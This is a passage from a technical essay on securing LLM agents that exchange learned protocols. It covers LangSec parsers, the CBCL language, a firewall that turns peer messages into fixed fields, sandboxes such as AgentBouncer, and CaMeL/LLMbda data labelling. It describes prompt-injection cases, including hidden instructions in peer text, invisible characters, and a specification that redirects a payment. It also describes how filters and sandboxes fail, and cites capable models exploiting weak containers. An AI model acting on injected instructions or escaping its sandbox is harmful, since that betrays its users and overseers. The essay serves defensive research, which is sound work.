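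The Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's technical direction, took up the question in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023). The RFC agrees with Postel that software must survive bugs and attacks, but disagrees with him about input that the specification didn't foresee. If receivers quietly accept such input, faulty senders spread, and every new program has to tolerate the same faults. For example, some servers used to drop an encrypted connection if the opening message ended with an empty extension. Because these servers were common, every client developer had to know about the bug and arrange the message to avoid it.

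Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", in which receivers respond to such input with a clear error so that someone notices and fixes the cause. They answer Allman's point about growth by saying that designers should specify in advance what a receiver must do with an unknown field. A receiver that ignores the field is then following the specification rather than guessing.

A strict rule can still fail if it is too harsh. The standard for BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routes, originally required a network to reset its connection to a neighbour after one invalid update. But networks often pass on data from others, so the neighbour might not have caused the error. Many operators ignored the rule, and a later standard replaced it with milder responses to particular errors. Thomson and Schinazi also limit their advice to software that people can update. The board's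 approval was "broad but not unanimous", because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies in every situation.

Agents that write their own routines meet the condition about updates unusually well because they can replace a faulty parser in minutes. This removes much of the original reason for tolerating malformed input. But Thomson and Schinazi also rely on a community that maintains the specification, and a protocol that two unfamiliar agents have just negotiated doesn't have one. Agora adds a further difficulty because an agent whose routine fails goes back to natural language. Its language model then tries to work out what the sender meant, which makes it an extremely tolerant receiver.

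### When the reader is a language model

Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *Research Report: AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, apply the theory to two common features of AI systems, structured output and tool use. In structured output, a model replies in a fixed format, such as JSON with particular fields, so that an ordinary program can use the reply. In tool use, the model writes a command and a program carries it out. Maitai, a company that hosts and routes language models, told them that about 21 per cent of its customers' requests involved structured output and 33 per cent involved tools.

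Both features place an ordinary parser behind the model. Von Hippel and Miyazono say that developers usually extend these parsers bit by bit as customers ask for features, and run them alongside the main application without isolation. An attacker who can influence the model may therefore trigger a bug in the parser. Von Hippel and Miyazono want parsers that assume nothing about the model's output, and tool rules that a program can enforce, such as never letting a database tool delete data.

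LangSec already has a method for checking database queries. Dejector, a 2005 system described by Sassaman and colleagues, starts with queries the developer knows are good. It removes every rule from the database's grammar that these queries don't need, then generates a checker from the rules that remain. The checker rejects any query with a different structure, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Von Hippel and Miyazono cite attacks in which a tool ran whatever query the model produced, and a checker like this could have stopped many of them.

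Their evidence about industry practice is thin, as they acknowledge. They surveyed five founders of AI start-ups. Four used structured outputs or specialised languages, and only one had developed a custom parser, which doesn't suggest that custom parsers are common. But the argument doesn't depend on the survey. When a program reads a model's output, that output has a grammar or can be given one, so everything LangSec recommends applies.

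It is much harder to apply the theory to the text that goes into the model. A language model has no grammar that separates valid inputs from invalid ones. It responds to any text, so every input would pass a validity check. The receiver wants to know whether the text will make the model do something harmful, and no check against a grammar can establish that.

O'Connor puts agents with language models in the unrestricted class and writes that predicting whether an arbitrary message will cause harm means solving undecidable problems. This is reasonable for an agent whose tools can run any program, which is how O'Connor justifies the classification. It is less convincing for the model alone, which does a limited amount of computation on a limited amount of text, so in principle somebody could run it on a message and see what happens. In practice, there are far too many possible messages to try,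 and there is no exact definition of harm to test them against.

Schneier compares the situation to the telephone network of the 1960s, when people could make free calls by whistling a tone into a pay phone because the network carried commands and voices on the same channel. The problem lasted until AT&T moved the commands to a separate channel. Dejector similarly protects databases by fixing the structure of a query so that data can't alter it. But Schneier argues that nobody can yet separate data from commands in a language model, because much of its power comes from letting data change what it does.

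Putting a filter in front of the model doesn't remove the problem. Sassaman and colleagues made this point about intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic to a vulnerable system for signs of attack. A detector has to interpret the traffic the same way the system does, or it will miss attacks that exploit the difference. A second language model that screens text for the first has the same weakness, and it also needs protection from prompt injection.

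Simple checks on incoming text can still help. Von Hippel and Miyazono mention an attack that used invisible characters in configuration files to trick AI systems into writing malicious code. A receiver can use a regular grammar to check that a text contains only visible characters, which at least means that a human reviewer can see all the text the model receives.

### Whether agents can do without natural language

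An objection to applying LangSec to agents is that they are useful largely because they understand natural language. An agent that accepted only formats with a simple grammar could not read an email and would have the same limits as the conventional interfaces that Agora was meant to improve on.

O'Connor would let agents add new vocabulary to a shared language but keep every message, including the definitions of new words, within the deterministic context-free class. Von Hippel and Miyazono are less restrictive and would let a model read and write anything, as long as developers specify what its output must look like and a program checks the output before it takes effect. They expect AI systems to produce far too much for people to review. In their slides for a talk, *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, they also suggest isolating custom parsers by default, in case the checks fail.

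Under this approach, the specification of a learned protocol would include a formal grammar. A parser generator could turn the grammar into a parser without a language model, so nothing in the surrounding prose could change which messages the receiver accepts. The sender would still write the grammar, but the receiver could use a program to check that it belongs to a simple class. Many parser generators already check this because they only work on such grammars.

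The model would still have to write the code that acts on the messages. In the weather protocol, the location can be any text. A stricter grammar could limit it to sixty characters, allowing only letters, spaces and hyphens, and Bob's routine could then look for an exact match in its list of places. But if the routine passes the location to a language model to work out which town Alice means, Bob's model is again reading text from a stranger.

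A message can also follow the grammar and still be harmful. Sassaman and colleagues' theory excludes cases where receivers decode a message correctly but act on it differently. A grammar for payment requests can ensure that the account number has the right number of digits, but not that Alice owes the money.

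## Agent languages that can grow without becoming uncheckable

An agent that accepts only one fixed grammar can check every message, but it can't learn new kinds of message from its peers. In CBCL, O'Connor's agent language, agents teach each other new vocabulary under rules that keep every message easy to parse. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes letting peers write freely and reducing each message to a limited set of fields before the receiver's main model sees it.

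### How agents teach each other dialects

CBCL takes its name, Common Business Communication Language, from a 1982 proposal by the AI pioneer John McCarthy. He wanted programs that could only order goods by stock number to be able to learn later to ask about prices. In an early draft from 2025, O'Connor describes a warehouse robot that asks to "load-battery" at a charging station that only knows the word "charge". If the vocabulary is fixed, a programmer has to resolve the mismatch. O'Connor considers Agora the closest existing design, but objects that it has none of LangSec's guarantees.

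A CBCL message is a bracketed list that can contain other lists. The core language has eight message types. Agents use *tell*, *ask* and *reply* to exchange information, *hello* and *bye* to start and end a conversation, and *ok*, *error* and *cancel* to confirm that something worked, report that it failed, or call off an earlier request.

In CBCL, a dialect is a named set of additional message types. An agent defines a dialect in an ordinary CBCL message, so the receiver can read the definition with its existing parser. A separate language for definitions would need a second parser, which could have its own bugs. An agent can also ask a peer whether it knows a dialect, and send the definition if it doesn't.

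Each new message type has a template for rewriting it as a core message. The receiver copies the template and fills in the values from the message. A template can choose between alternatives by comparing a value from the message with a fixed value, but it can't repeat a step. The receiver rewrites each message only once and doesn't look for more dialect messages in the result. Unlike an Agora agent, a CBCL agent needs no language model to install what a peer has sent, because the same small program applies every template.

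### A dialect for tracking shipments

O'Connor's main example is a dialect called "logistics", which adds a message type called "track-shipment". The sender must give a package number and may also give a route and a priority. The definition sets its own limits on expansion: 16 levels of nesting, 4,096 characters and 1,000 milliseconds for checking. An agent that has installed the dialect might then receive this message:

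`(lang logistics (track-shipment "PKG-123" :route "A->B"))`

The agent looks up "track-shipment" in the logistics dialect and fills in the template:

| Part of the template | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Core message type | *tell*, copied from the template |
| Recipient | The tracking service, copied from the template |
| Package | PKG-123, from the message |
| Route | A->B, from the message |
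| Priority, or "normal" if the sender gave none | "normal" |
| Subject area | Logistics, copied from the template |

The result is a core message that tells the tracking service about a request for package PKG-123. The definition also includes a worked example for another package. A receiver can expand this example itself and compare its result with the one given before claiming to support the dialect.

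CBCL translates the new vocabulary in a shipment request into core messages, but somebody still has to write the code that lets the tracking service act on them, or a language model has to interpret them. In Agora, a routine such as Bob's both translates the message and acts on it.

### Three rules and a label

Before an agent installs a dialect, it checks three rules:

1. *No recursion.* A template can't refer to its own message type, either directly or through a chain of other types.

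2. *Limits on resources.* A dialect must declare limits no higher than 64 levels of nesting, 8,192 characters of expanded text and 1,000 milliseconds of checking. The agent also enforces the limits each time it expands a message.

3. *No changes to the core.* A dialect can't redefine any of the eight core message types.

The exact limits are somewhat arbitrary. In a draft internet standard from November 2025, O'Connor recommends at most 32 levels of nesting but allows five seconds for checking.

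These rules limit what a dialect can make the receiver do, but they don't explain why the whole language stays in the deterministic context-free class. Combining two languages from this class can produce one outside it. Suppose a message in one dialect is a row of a's followed by the same number of b's, while in another it is a row of a's followed by twice as many b's. A parser with a stack can check either dialect alone. But when a parser for both reaches the b's, it has to remove a symbol from the stack either for every b or for every second b, and it can't determine which from what it has read so far.

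CBCL solves this by requiring every dialect message to be inside a wrapper that starts with the word "lang" and the dialect's name, as in the shipment example. The parser reads the name first to determine which definitions apply. The core language is deterministic, and each new dialect adds one branch labelled with its name, so the language remains deterministic however many dialects an agent installs. This works only if all the names are different, so a receiver rejects a dialect that has the same name as one it already has but a different hash.

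O'Connor's draft standard gave a weaker argument, based partly on the claim that deterministic languages stay deterministic when strings from one replace symbols in another. That claim is false in general. The 2026 paper uses the labels instead, and O'Connor proved that version in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### What O'Connor proved and tested

Lean checked 176 theorems about CBCL, 50 of them about keeping the language deterministic. Others show that the parser always finishes, that it accepts exactly the messages in the formal grammar, and that the recursion check finds every loop without false alarms. The theorems cover a model of CBCL and a parser that O'Connor generated from it. For practical use, O'Connor wrote a separate library in Rust and tested it against the generated parser, but did not prove it correct.

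O'Connor also tested several kinds of hostile input. The receiver refused to install dialects in which a message type referred to itself, two types referred to each other, or a definition changed the meaning of *tell*. It also stopped processing messages that were too deeply nested or grew too large when expanded. O'Connor wrote the rules to stop these attacks, so the tests confirm that the software works as intended but not that the rules are sufficient.

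The checks are fast. On an Apple M4 computer, processing a definition from start to finish took about one microsecond, and the recursion check on a full dialect took 1.8 microseconds. Dialects can also spread quickly. In a simulation of 100 agents that could all contact each other, a dialect reached every agent in about three rounds when each transmission had an 80 per cent chance of success.

### What the rules leave open

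A CBCL template can't perform many useful checks, such as adding up the lines of an invoice, calculating a checksum from other fields or confirming that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. These checks need a loop or a comparison between fields, so developers have to write them in ordinary code. O'Connor accepts this limit in exchange for a smaller attack surface. The limit matters less for basic parsing, because brackets and quotation marks show where each part of a message ends. This means CBCL messages don't need the kind of length field that caused Heartbleed.

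Trust is a larger gap. Agents can sign dialects, but O'Connor leaves others to distribute the keys, vouch for their owners and revoke keys that are no longer safe. The draft standard tells receivers to reject unsigned dialects from unknown agents on a network, but signatures have the same limit here as in ANP. An agent can uninstall a bad dialect, but CBCL has no procedure for recalling one that has spread to other agents.

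O'Connor also acknowledges that CBCL can't guarantee that two agents give a message the same meaning. The worked examples help, but the dialect's author writes them, as with DelftClaw's test vectors. They can show that two agents expand a message in the same way, but not that both will then do the same thing with it.

O'Connor goes too far in claiming that CBCL addresses an underlying cause of prompt injection because its parser never confuses definitions with content. The parser does keep them separate, but a *tell* message can contain any quoted text, and a language model may read it. O'Connor's security tests covered the parser and template expansion, but not a language model reading the result.

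### Turning free text into fixed fields

Abdelnabi and colleagues consider a personal assistant that deals with companies' agents on its user's behalf, for example to book a holiday. The companies' agents write in natural language, which lets them apply pressure, make misleading claims or include instructions aimed at the assistant. A filter that tries to detect manipulation has to recognise every possible wording, because an attacker needs only one that it misses.

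Their "Language Converter Firewall" therefore gives the assistant a form instead of the original message. The form has a limited set of keys, such as "star_rating", and a rule for the value of each one. Some values must come from a list, and others must be a number, a date or a combination such as a range of dates. There is no key for general comments. Each message goes through three stages:

1. *Conversion.* A language model reads the message and fills in the form.

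2. *Verification.* An ordinary program checks every field and removes any that has an unknown key or an invalid value.

3. *Replacement of names.* The program replaces free text, such as the name of a hotel, with a label such as "hotel_1". It restores the real name when the assistant replies.

In one example, a travel agent offers two hotels in Berlin. It also asks where the user works, and suggests that a corporate rate might save 15 to 20 per cent. The program deals with the converted message as follows:

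| Field | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dates: 15 to 18 March | Kept | Both dates are valid |
| Rating: 4 stars | Kept | A whole number from 1 to 5 |
| Price: €145 per night | Kept | A valid number |
| Name: Marriott Potsdamer Platz | Replaced with "hotel_1" | Free text |
| Request for the employer's name | Removed | No such key |
| Possible savings of 15 to 20 per cent | Removed | No such key |
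| Request to confirm the budget | Kept | A permitted yes-or-no field |

The assistant can compare the hotels without seeing the sales pitch. Even if a hotel's name contained an instruction, the assistant would see only the label.

The verifier can't catch every error the converting model makes, although Abdelnabi and colleagues write that it does. If the model wrote €415 instead of €145, the price would still be a valid number. This matters less if the peer is hostile, because the peer can at most trick the model into producing another valid form, and it could have quoted €415 itself. The greater risk is that the model garbles an honest offer.

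The verifier is also more tolerant than LangSec recommends. Momot and colleagues would reject an invalid message, whereas the verifier removes the invalid parts and keeps the rest. Ordinary messages contain so much that doesn't fit the form that rejecting every invalid message would leave very few. But removing one part of a message can change the meaning of another. For example, if a price applied only to week-long stays and the form had no field for that condition, the assistant would see the price without the condition.

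### Learning the form from ordinary conversations

Abdelnabi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate the forms. For each subject, they gave the model eight ordinary conversations, four for each of two fictional users. The model listed the kinds of information in the conversations and the values each kind could take, using free text only for names. The forms had between 112 and 217 keys. A person can review the forms, and the researchers checked that they contained little free text.

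Attacks were deliberately left out of these conversations, because one in which someone tries to obtain the user's medical history might have led the model to add a key for that history.

The peer therefore has no part in writing the rules, unlike in Agora or CBCL. This is safer, but the assistant can't learn about a new service from the company that offers it. If a company's agent mentions something the form has no key for, that information is dropped until someone adds one. Abdelnabi and colleagues leave automatic updates to future work. They expect the method to work less well for open-ended tasks such as writing code, where much more has to be free text.

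The converter also eliminates most of Agora's savings because it calls a language model for every incoming message. If a peer learned to fill in the form itself, its messages would need only the verifier, which takes less than a millisecond.

### How well the converter worked

The experiments used ConVerse, a benchmark with 12 fictional users and 864 attacks across travel planning, insurance and property. In each test, one model played the assistant, the company's agent and the user's computer environment. GPT-5 judged the results against criteria written in advance. Security attacks tried to make the assistant do things such as exceed the user's budget, delete plans or send emails without permission. Privacy attacks tried to obtain information that the task didn't require.

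The researchers combined the converter with a second filter for the user's own data, which replaces a home address in Paris with "Paris area", for instance. These are the average rates at which attacks succeeded across all three subjects:

| Model | Security attacks, no filters | Security attacks, both filters | Privacy attacks, no filters | Privacy attacks, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.4% | 3.4% | 84.7% | 10.2% |
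| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 4.2% | 72.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 1.0% | 37.9% | 10.2% |

The converter accounts for most of the improvement in security. In travel planning with GPT-5, the converter alone cut the success rate of security attacks from 55.3 to 1.1 per cent, while the data filter alone cut it only to 30.8 per cent. The rate with both was 3.3 per cent, but the difference from 1.1 per cent is about two attacks and is probably due to chance. The converter also cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 88.5 to 20.7 per cent, and adding the data filter reduced it to 7.8 per cent.

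The assistants mostly remained as useful as before. In the security tests across all subjects, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 7.71 to 8.07, perhaps because less manipulation interfered with its planning. Its plans covered almost as many of the tasks' required parts, at 95.7 per cent compared with 96.5 per cent before. But in the privacy tests, GPT-5's coverage fell from 96.6 to 91.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage in travel planning fell from 90.5 to 86.7 per cent.

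The forms also worked for people whose conversations were not used to create them. With GPT-5, privacy attacks in travel planning succeeded 9.1 per cent of the time against new users and 6.4 per cent against the original ones. When the researchers used only a quarter of the example conversations, one of 12 security attacks succeeded, compared with six of 12 without the filters. That test is too small to show how much data the method needs.

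The results are strong, although the models are now more than a year old. The attacking agents could adapt during a conversation, but their goals came from a benchmark for assistants in general. An attacker that focused on what the form permits would be a harder test.

### Letting a model write the grammar

Many formats are neither bracketed lists nor simple forms, and a receiver that wants to support one needs a parser for it. Instead of having a language model write the parser directly, a developer can have it write a formal grammar and use a proven tool to turn the grammar into code. Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, tried this with GPT-4 on 20 internet formats:

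1. The model reads the published standard and describes the format in 3D, a small language for message formats. One rule might be that a one-byte field must contain 0, 1 or 2.

2. A program checks the description for errors of syntax and type, and sends any back to the model to correct.

3. Another program generates test messages. Wireshark, a widely used tool for inspecting network traffic, labels them valid or invalid, and the model revises its description if it disagrees with the labels.

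4. A tool called EverParse converts the finished description into a parser in the language C. The parser comes with a proof that it accepts exactly the messages in the description and never reads memory outside them.

A misleading specification can still lead the model to write the wrong grammar, and the parser may then accept the wrong messages. But the damage is more limited than with freely written code, because the parser won't have the memory errors common in parsers written by hand.

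At first, the model produced a description that passed all the tests for nine of the 20 formats. Most of the failures occurred because Wireshark accepts many messages that break the published standards. After two of the researchers corrected the labels, at least one description passed for every format. This scoring is somewhat generous because the corrections came after the failures.

A description could pass the tests and still be wrong. One description of ARP, a protocol that links network addresses to devices, allowed any amount of extra data at the end of a message, and it passed because no test contained extra data. Fakhoury and colleagues also compared the model's descriptions of seven formats with ones that EverParse's developers had written by hand. Two pairs were equivalent. In three cases the human version was wrong, and in two the model had left out necessary checks. One missing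 check was on a message's total length, the same kind of omission that caused Heartbleed.

The comparison is useful for agents. A program called Z3 searches for a message that one description accepts and the other rejects, or proves that no such message exists. This often works even for formats outside the class that LangSec recommends, and Z3 rarely timed out on the ones in this study. A small language with good tools may therefore be a practical alternative to CBCL's stricter limits.

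Developers have since used similar methods to check existing software. *Large Language Models for Validating Network Protocol Parsers* (2025) describes a system in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes one 3D description from a program's code and another from the published standard. Differences between them point to possible bugs. Using two sources helps because a specification that a model derives only from the code may repeat the code's mistakes. Julien Vanegue of Bloomberg raised this problem in a talk at a May workshop, according to the programme from LangSec (2026). His experiments on several million lines of open-source software needed separate checks on the model's specifications to reach high accuracy.

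The main difficulty is still getting the meaning right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys work on translating English into temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The leading models wrote valid formulas more than 90 per cent of the time, but these often failed to express the intended rule. Developers can check a model's grammar for an established internet format against Wireshark or an expert's version, but when a peer has just invented a protocol, the only references may be the peer's own description and examples.

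### Valid messages that ask for something harmful

In all these designs, a valid message can still be harmful. Sometimes the problem is that the sender lacks permission, which a parser can help detect. In *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026) use EverParse to build a parser that accepts a request only if the sender has permission to make it.

Trusted code first puts the request, the sender's role and permissions, and up to eight access rules into a 75-byte block. The parser accepts the block only if at least one rule allows the request and the sender has not made too many requests recently. For example, if the rules let an administrator change a security policy but let an operator only read it, the parser accepts a valid change request from the administrator and rejects the same request from the operator. The role comes from the login record, so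 the operator can't claim to be an administrator in the message. If there are no active rules, the parser rejects everything.

Iammongkol and colleagues proved that the parser makes the right decision for every request and every set of rules in their small policy language, so an owner can change the rules for existing services without a new proof. But the proof guarantees only that the parser follows the rules, not that the rules are wise. Someone still has to decide what a stranger's agent may do.

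Permission also doesn't guarantee that an offer is honest or good for the user. About three-quarters of the security attacks that got past Abdelnabi and colleagues' filters were attempts to change the user's choices, mostly in insurance. An agent would offer a real product or an optional extra that the user didn't need. The offer fitted the form, and the assistant had permission to accept it. The remaining failures were the assistant's own mistakes, such as giving a manager details of a holiday when the user had only asked it to say they were unavailable.

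These failures support the objection, but they were a small share of the original problem. For GPT-5, more than half of the security attacks worked when the peer could write freely, but very few worked when it had to use the form. Most of the successful attacks had relied on persuasion or instructions that the form couldn't carry.

False information can still get through, because a made-up price is as valid as a real one. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their converter could make fraud harder to notice, since it removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. They suggest checking numbers against a trusted source and flagging implausible offers, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night. They point out that buyers already rely on reviews, booking confirmations and the law to protect them from dishonest sellers. An agent that meets an unknown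 peer on an open network may have none of these protections.

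## The case for confining whatever a learned protocol does

Signatures, test vectors and simple grammars help a receiver decide which specifications to accept. Another view is that the receiver will sometimes accept a hostile one anyway, so safety has to come from limiting what any accepted protocol can do.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) bases its version of the case for confinement on design rules that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. These include least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and complete mediation, which means checking every access and not just the first.

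### Earlier systems that ran other people's code

Operating systems have long had to run code they didn't trust. A program that monitors a network usually wants only some of the packets, the small blocks of data that networks carry. Copying every packet out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, is slow. *The BSD Packet Filter* (McCanne and Jacobson, 1992) describes a system in which the program gives the kernel a small filter to run, so that unwanted packets are discarded early. The kernel checks that the filter only jumps forwards, so the filter can't loop and always finishes.

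Linux now has a much more powerful successor, eBPF. Before Linux loads an eBPF program, a verifier checks that the program will stay within its own memory and finish on every input. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,766 flaws in eBPF. Of these, 520 were in the verifier and 222 in the compiler that translates approved programs into machine code. Another 1,851, about two-thirds, were in the runtime, which includes the kernel services that programs use after passing the check. Most records come from repairs to the Linux source code rather than public vulnerability reports, so many of the flaws may never have been useful to an attacker.

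One verifier flaw involved pointers, which are values that hold memory addresses. The verifier had a list of pointer types, and programs couldn't do arithmetic on those types until they had checked that the pointer wasn't empty. Linux 5.8 introduced a new type that nobody added to the list, and the verifier allowed arithmetic on any type not listed. A list of permitted types would have failed more safely, since a forgotten entry would only have blocked a harmless program.

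Web browsers faced the same problem in the 1990s with applets, small Java programs supplied by websites. Java programs reach the browser as bytecode, a compact form that a verifier checks before running, in part to make sure that a program can't treat an ordinary number as a memory address. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) found many flaws in two early browsers, some of them caused by differences between the Java language and its bytecode. *Securing Java* describes a later flaw in Sun's verifier, since patched, which let code declare room for fewer variables than it received. As with Heartbleed, the verifier had failed to compare two numbers. Researchers also found a weakness in the checking method itself: some valid Java programs took so long to check that they could tie up a server.

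PLAN, a language from the University of Pennsylvania, was designed for "active networks", in which packets carry small programs for routers to run. It had no unlimited loops, so every program finished, and each packet had a budget that limited how far it could spread. But a short program could still take an extremely long time to run. A successor, SNAP, limited running time in proportion to the packet's length.

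Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed proof-carrying code, which gives a program's supplier the difficult work of proving it safe. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel doesn't have to trust the supplier, because it checks the proof and rejects a false one. Necula and Lee's packet filters took one to three milliseconds to check and then ran without further checks, faster than filters written for McCanne and Jacobson's system.

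Linux researchers have revived the idea because the eBPF verifier rejects many safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. If the first takes up 300 bytes, the program limits the second to 500, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier calculates the two ranges separately. Because each piece could be as large as 800 bytes, it calculates a possible total of 1,600 and rejects the program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) counts 72 times that developers of popular eBPF projects had to rework safe programs for reasons like this.

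With proof-carrying code, the supplier can prove that the total is always 800. But Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the kernel's proof checker. Some steps accepted the supplier's conclusion without checking it, and a forged proof could get an unsafe program approved. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs, and it runs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker. Keel still depends on the verifier to state correctly what needs proving.

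Most of these failures were in the software that enforced the rules. This is a reason to confine a learned protocol with limits simple enough for a small, well-tested program to enforce.

### Limiting what a routine can reach

DelftClaw applies the packet filter's approach to routines by limiting them to a small subset of Python with no outside access. The agent's own software handles its keys and network connections, so the generated code never needs access to them.

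Emilov did not test these limits against attempts to escape, and Python is hard to restrict. Its developers disabled rexec, an earlier restricted mode, in 2003 because they couldn't readily fix its security holes.

A routine with no outside access is of limited use. Bob's routine, for instance, needs to read the forecast database. The safest way to allow this is probably through a single function that takes a place and a date, returns a forecast, and can't run any other query. That function would have the same role as the kernel services in which most eBPF flaws occurred, so it should check the place and date itself, even if the routine is supposed to have checked them already.

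A sandbox adds a second barrier by isolating the whole program that runs the routine. Many developers use containers, which give each program its own view of the system but share one kernel. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a single kernel flaw is enough for code to escape from a container. Two established tools, gVisor and Kata Containers, strengthen the barrier. gVisor handles the program's requests in a separate layer so fewer reach the shared kernel, but this slows programs that make many requests. Kata Containers runs each group of containers in a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

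The sandbox's configuration matters too. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which capable models could find and exploit weaknesses in badly configured containers. A sandbox for generated code should contain no passwords or access keys, and it should have a read-only file system and limits on memory and processing time. It should last for only one session, because otherwise one user's session could contaminate the next.

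Sandboxes usually apply the same rules to every task. Joos and Pradel (2026) argue in *AgentBouncer* that fixed rules are either too strict or too loose for agents that write software, because their tasks vary so much. AgentBouncer controls system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a network. The kernel holds each call that needs supervision until AgentBouncer allows or denies it. AgentBouncer's default list of 60 rules permits common harmless calls. For the rest, a language model judges whether the call is safe and whether the task needs it, and AgentBouncer reuses the answer if the same call recurs.

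In one test, a tool meant to check the format of a code change also secretly deleted a system file. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion, and the agent completed its task. Another defence detected the deletion and stopped the program, but only after the file was gone.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 340 attacks, which combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of reaching the agent, such as a malicious tool or a planted script. AgentBouncer reduced the number of successful attacks from 338 to 36. When it was not under attack, the agent solved 72.9 per cent of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5 per cent without it. AgentBouncer's supervision added 47 seconds and $0.0036 per task.

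The remaining 36 successes matter because a hostile peer may be able to try many times. AgentBouncer's model also reads the agent's explanation for each action, and an attacker may have influenced that explanation. Fixed rules should work better for a routine than for a programming agent. A weather routine, for example, needs the same few system calls every time, so its owner could block all the others.

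### Keeping the planner away from the peer's text

Restricting the routine doesn't protect the model that reads the specification. If that model can also send email or pay bills, an instruction hidden in the text could cause harm before any routine exists.

Zhang and colleagues propose giving each task to a disposable agent that receives only the data it needs. Only this agent talks to outside services, and the system deletes it when the task ends, so an injected instruction can't affect later tasks. Until then, the agent can still misuse any access the task requires.

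The programmer Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation, the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text directly. A quarantined model reads the text and returns information from it, but has no tools. An instruction in the text can therefore mislead the quarantined model without adding a step to the plan.

The text can still affect the data the plan uses. Suppose the plan is to send a report to the address in a file. An attacker who changes that address will receive the report, even though the steps are the ones the user wanted.

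CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by tracking where data comes from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes the plan as code in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the code and tags every value with its sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the inputs' tags and allows or denies the call. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what these checks can stop.

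*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents LLMbda, a small programming language for building agents of this kind. Each value can be labelled "untrusted", "secret", both or neither. A result computed from several values receives all their labels, so a program can't remove a label by copying a value or combining it with another. A tool can refuse inputs with a particular label.

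### A payment that a specification can't redirect

Suppose Bob starts charging for forecasts. Alice's owner asks Alice to adopt Bob's new protocol, report what it says about payment, and pay the first month's fee of €20 to Bob's account in the owner's address book. The specification says that fees should go to a different account, which belongs to an attacker. An agent built in LLMbda could handle this as follows:

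1. *Plan.* The privileged model writes a plan from the owner's request, without seeing the specification.

2. *Read.* The quarantined model reads the specification and returns the account number. The number gets the label "untrusted" because it came from a peer.

3. *Display.* The tool that shows messages to the owner accepts untrusted values, so the owner can see the account number.

4. *Pay.* The payment tool accepts only trusted inputs. It pays €20 to the account in the address book.

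| Value | Source | Label | May Alice display it? | May it determine who gets the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's saved account | Owner's address book | None | Yes | Yes |
| Account in the specification | Peer | Untrusted | Yes | No |
| A sentence containing that account | Peer and Alice's plan | Untrusted | Yes | No |

If the plan had mistakenly passed the specification's account number to the payment tool, the tool would have rejected it. This process doesn't depend on detecting that the specification is hostile, since the tool would reject an honest change of account too.

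A label protects only the inputs that the tool checks. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an email tool requires the subject and body to be trusted but not the recipient's address, because the agent has to take the address from an incoming email. An attacker could still change where the message goes, so whoever writes the tool has to decide which inputs need checking.

Labels can also cover the routine. A model has to read Bob's specification to write the routine, so the conversation that produces it is untrusted. In LLMbda, anything computed by code from such a conversation is also untrusted. Alice could display the temperature the routine returns, but the payment tool would reject an account number from the same routine, however the code had produced that number.

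### What the labels guarantee

CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a program that changes a variable only if an account balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change happens, so an unchanged variable stays public, and anyone who sees it can tell that the balance is high. LLMbda prevents this kind of leak by tracking the condition that led to each action. It stops the program if a secret condition would change a conversation that is supposed to stay public.

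CaMeL also has a gap in how it recovers from errors. If a plan fails, CaMeL tries again through ordinary Python code that doesn't track labels. Whether an attempt failed can depend on secret data, so repeated attempts could gradually reveal it. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, solves this by first testing its plan on an artificial copy of the environment. It gets access to real data only after the plan works, which also stops a retry from repeating a payment made in a failed attempt.

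LLMbda has a machine-checked proof of a property called noninterference. If two runs differ only in their untrusted data, a value that ends up labelled as trusted must have the same chance of each possible result in both runs. However, untrusted data may still affect whether a run finishes.

Garby and colleagues also calculated a limit on how much difference this exception can make. They add up the differences in probability between the two runs' results and divide by two. This figure is at most the average of the two runs' chances of not finishing. For instance, if one run always finishes and the other fails to finish 10 per cent of the time, the figure is at most 5 per cent.

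Some tasks are impossible if untrusted data can never affect an important action. LLMbda therefore lets a plan "endorse" a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. This is fairly safe if there are few possible values. The weather protocol has four words for the weather, so endorsing one gives the sender at most two bits of influence. Endorsing a free-text field could give the sender much more. The proof still guarantees that endorsing untrusted data can't expose secrets, but no longer that untrusted data can't affect trusted values.

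### How many tasks the agents could still do

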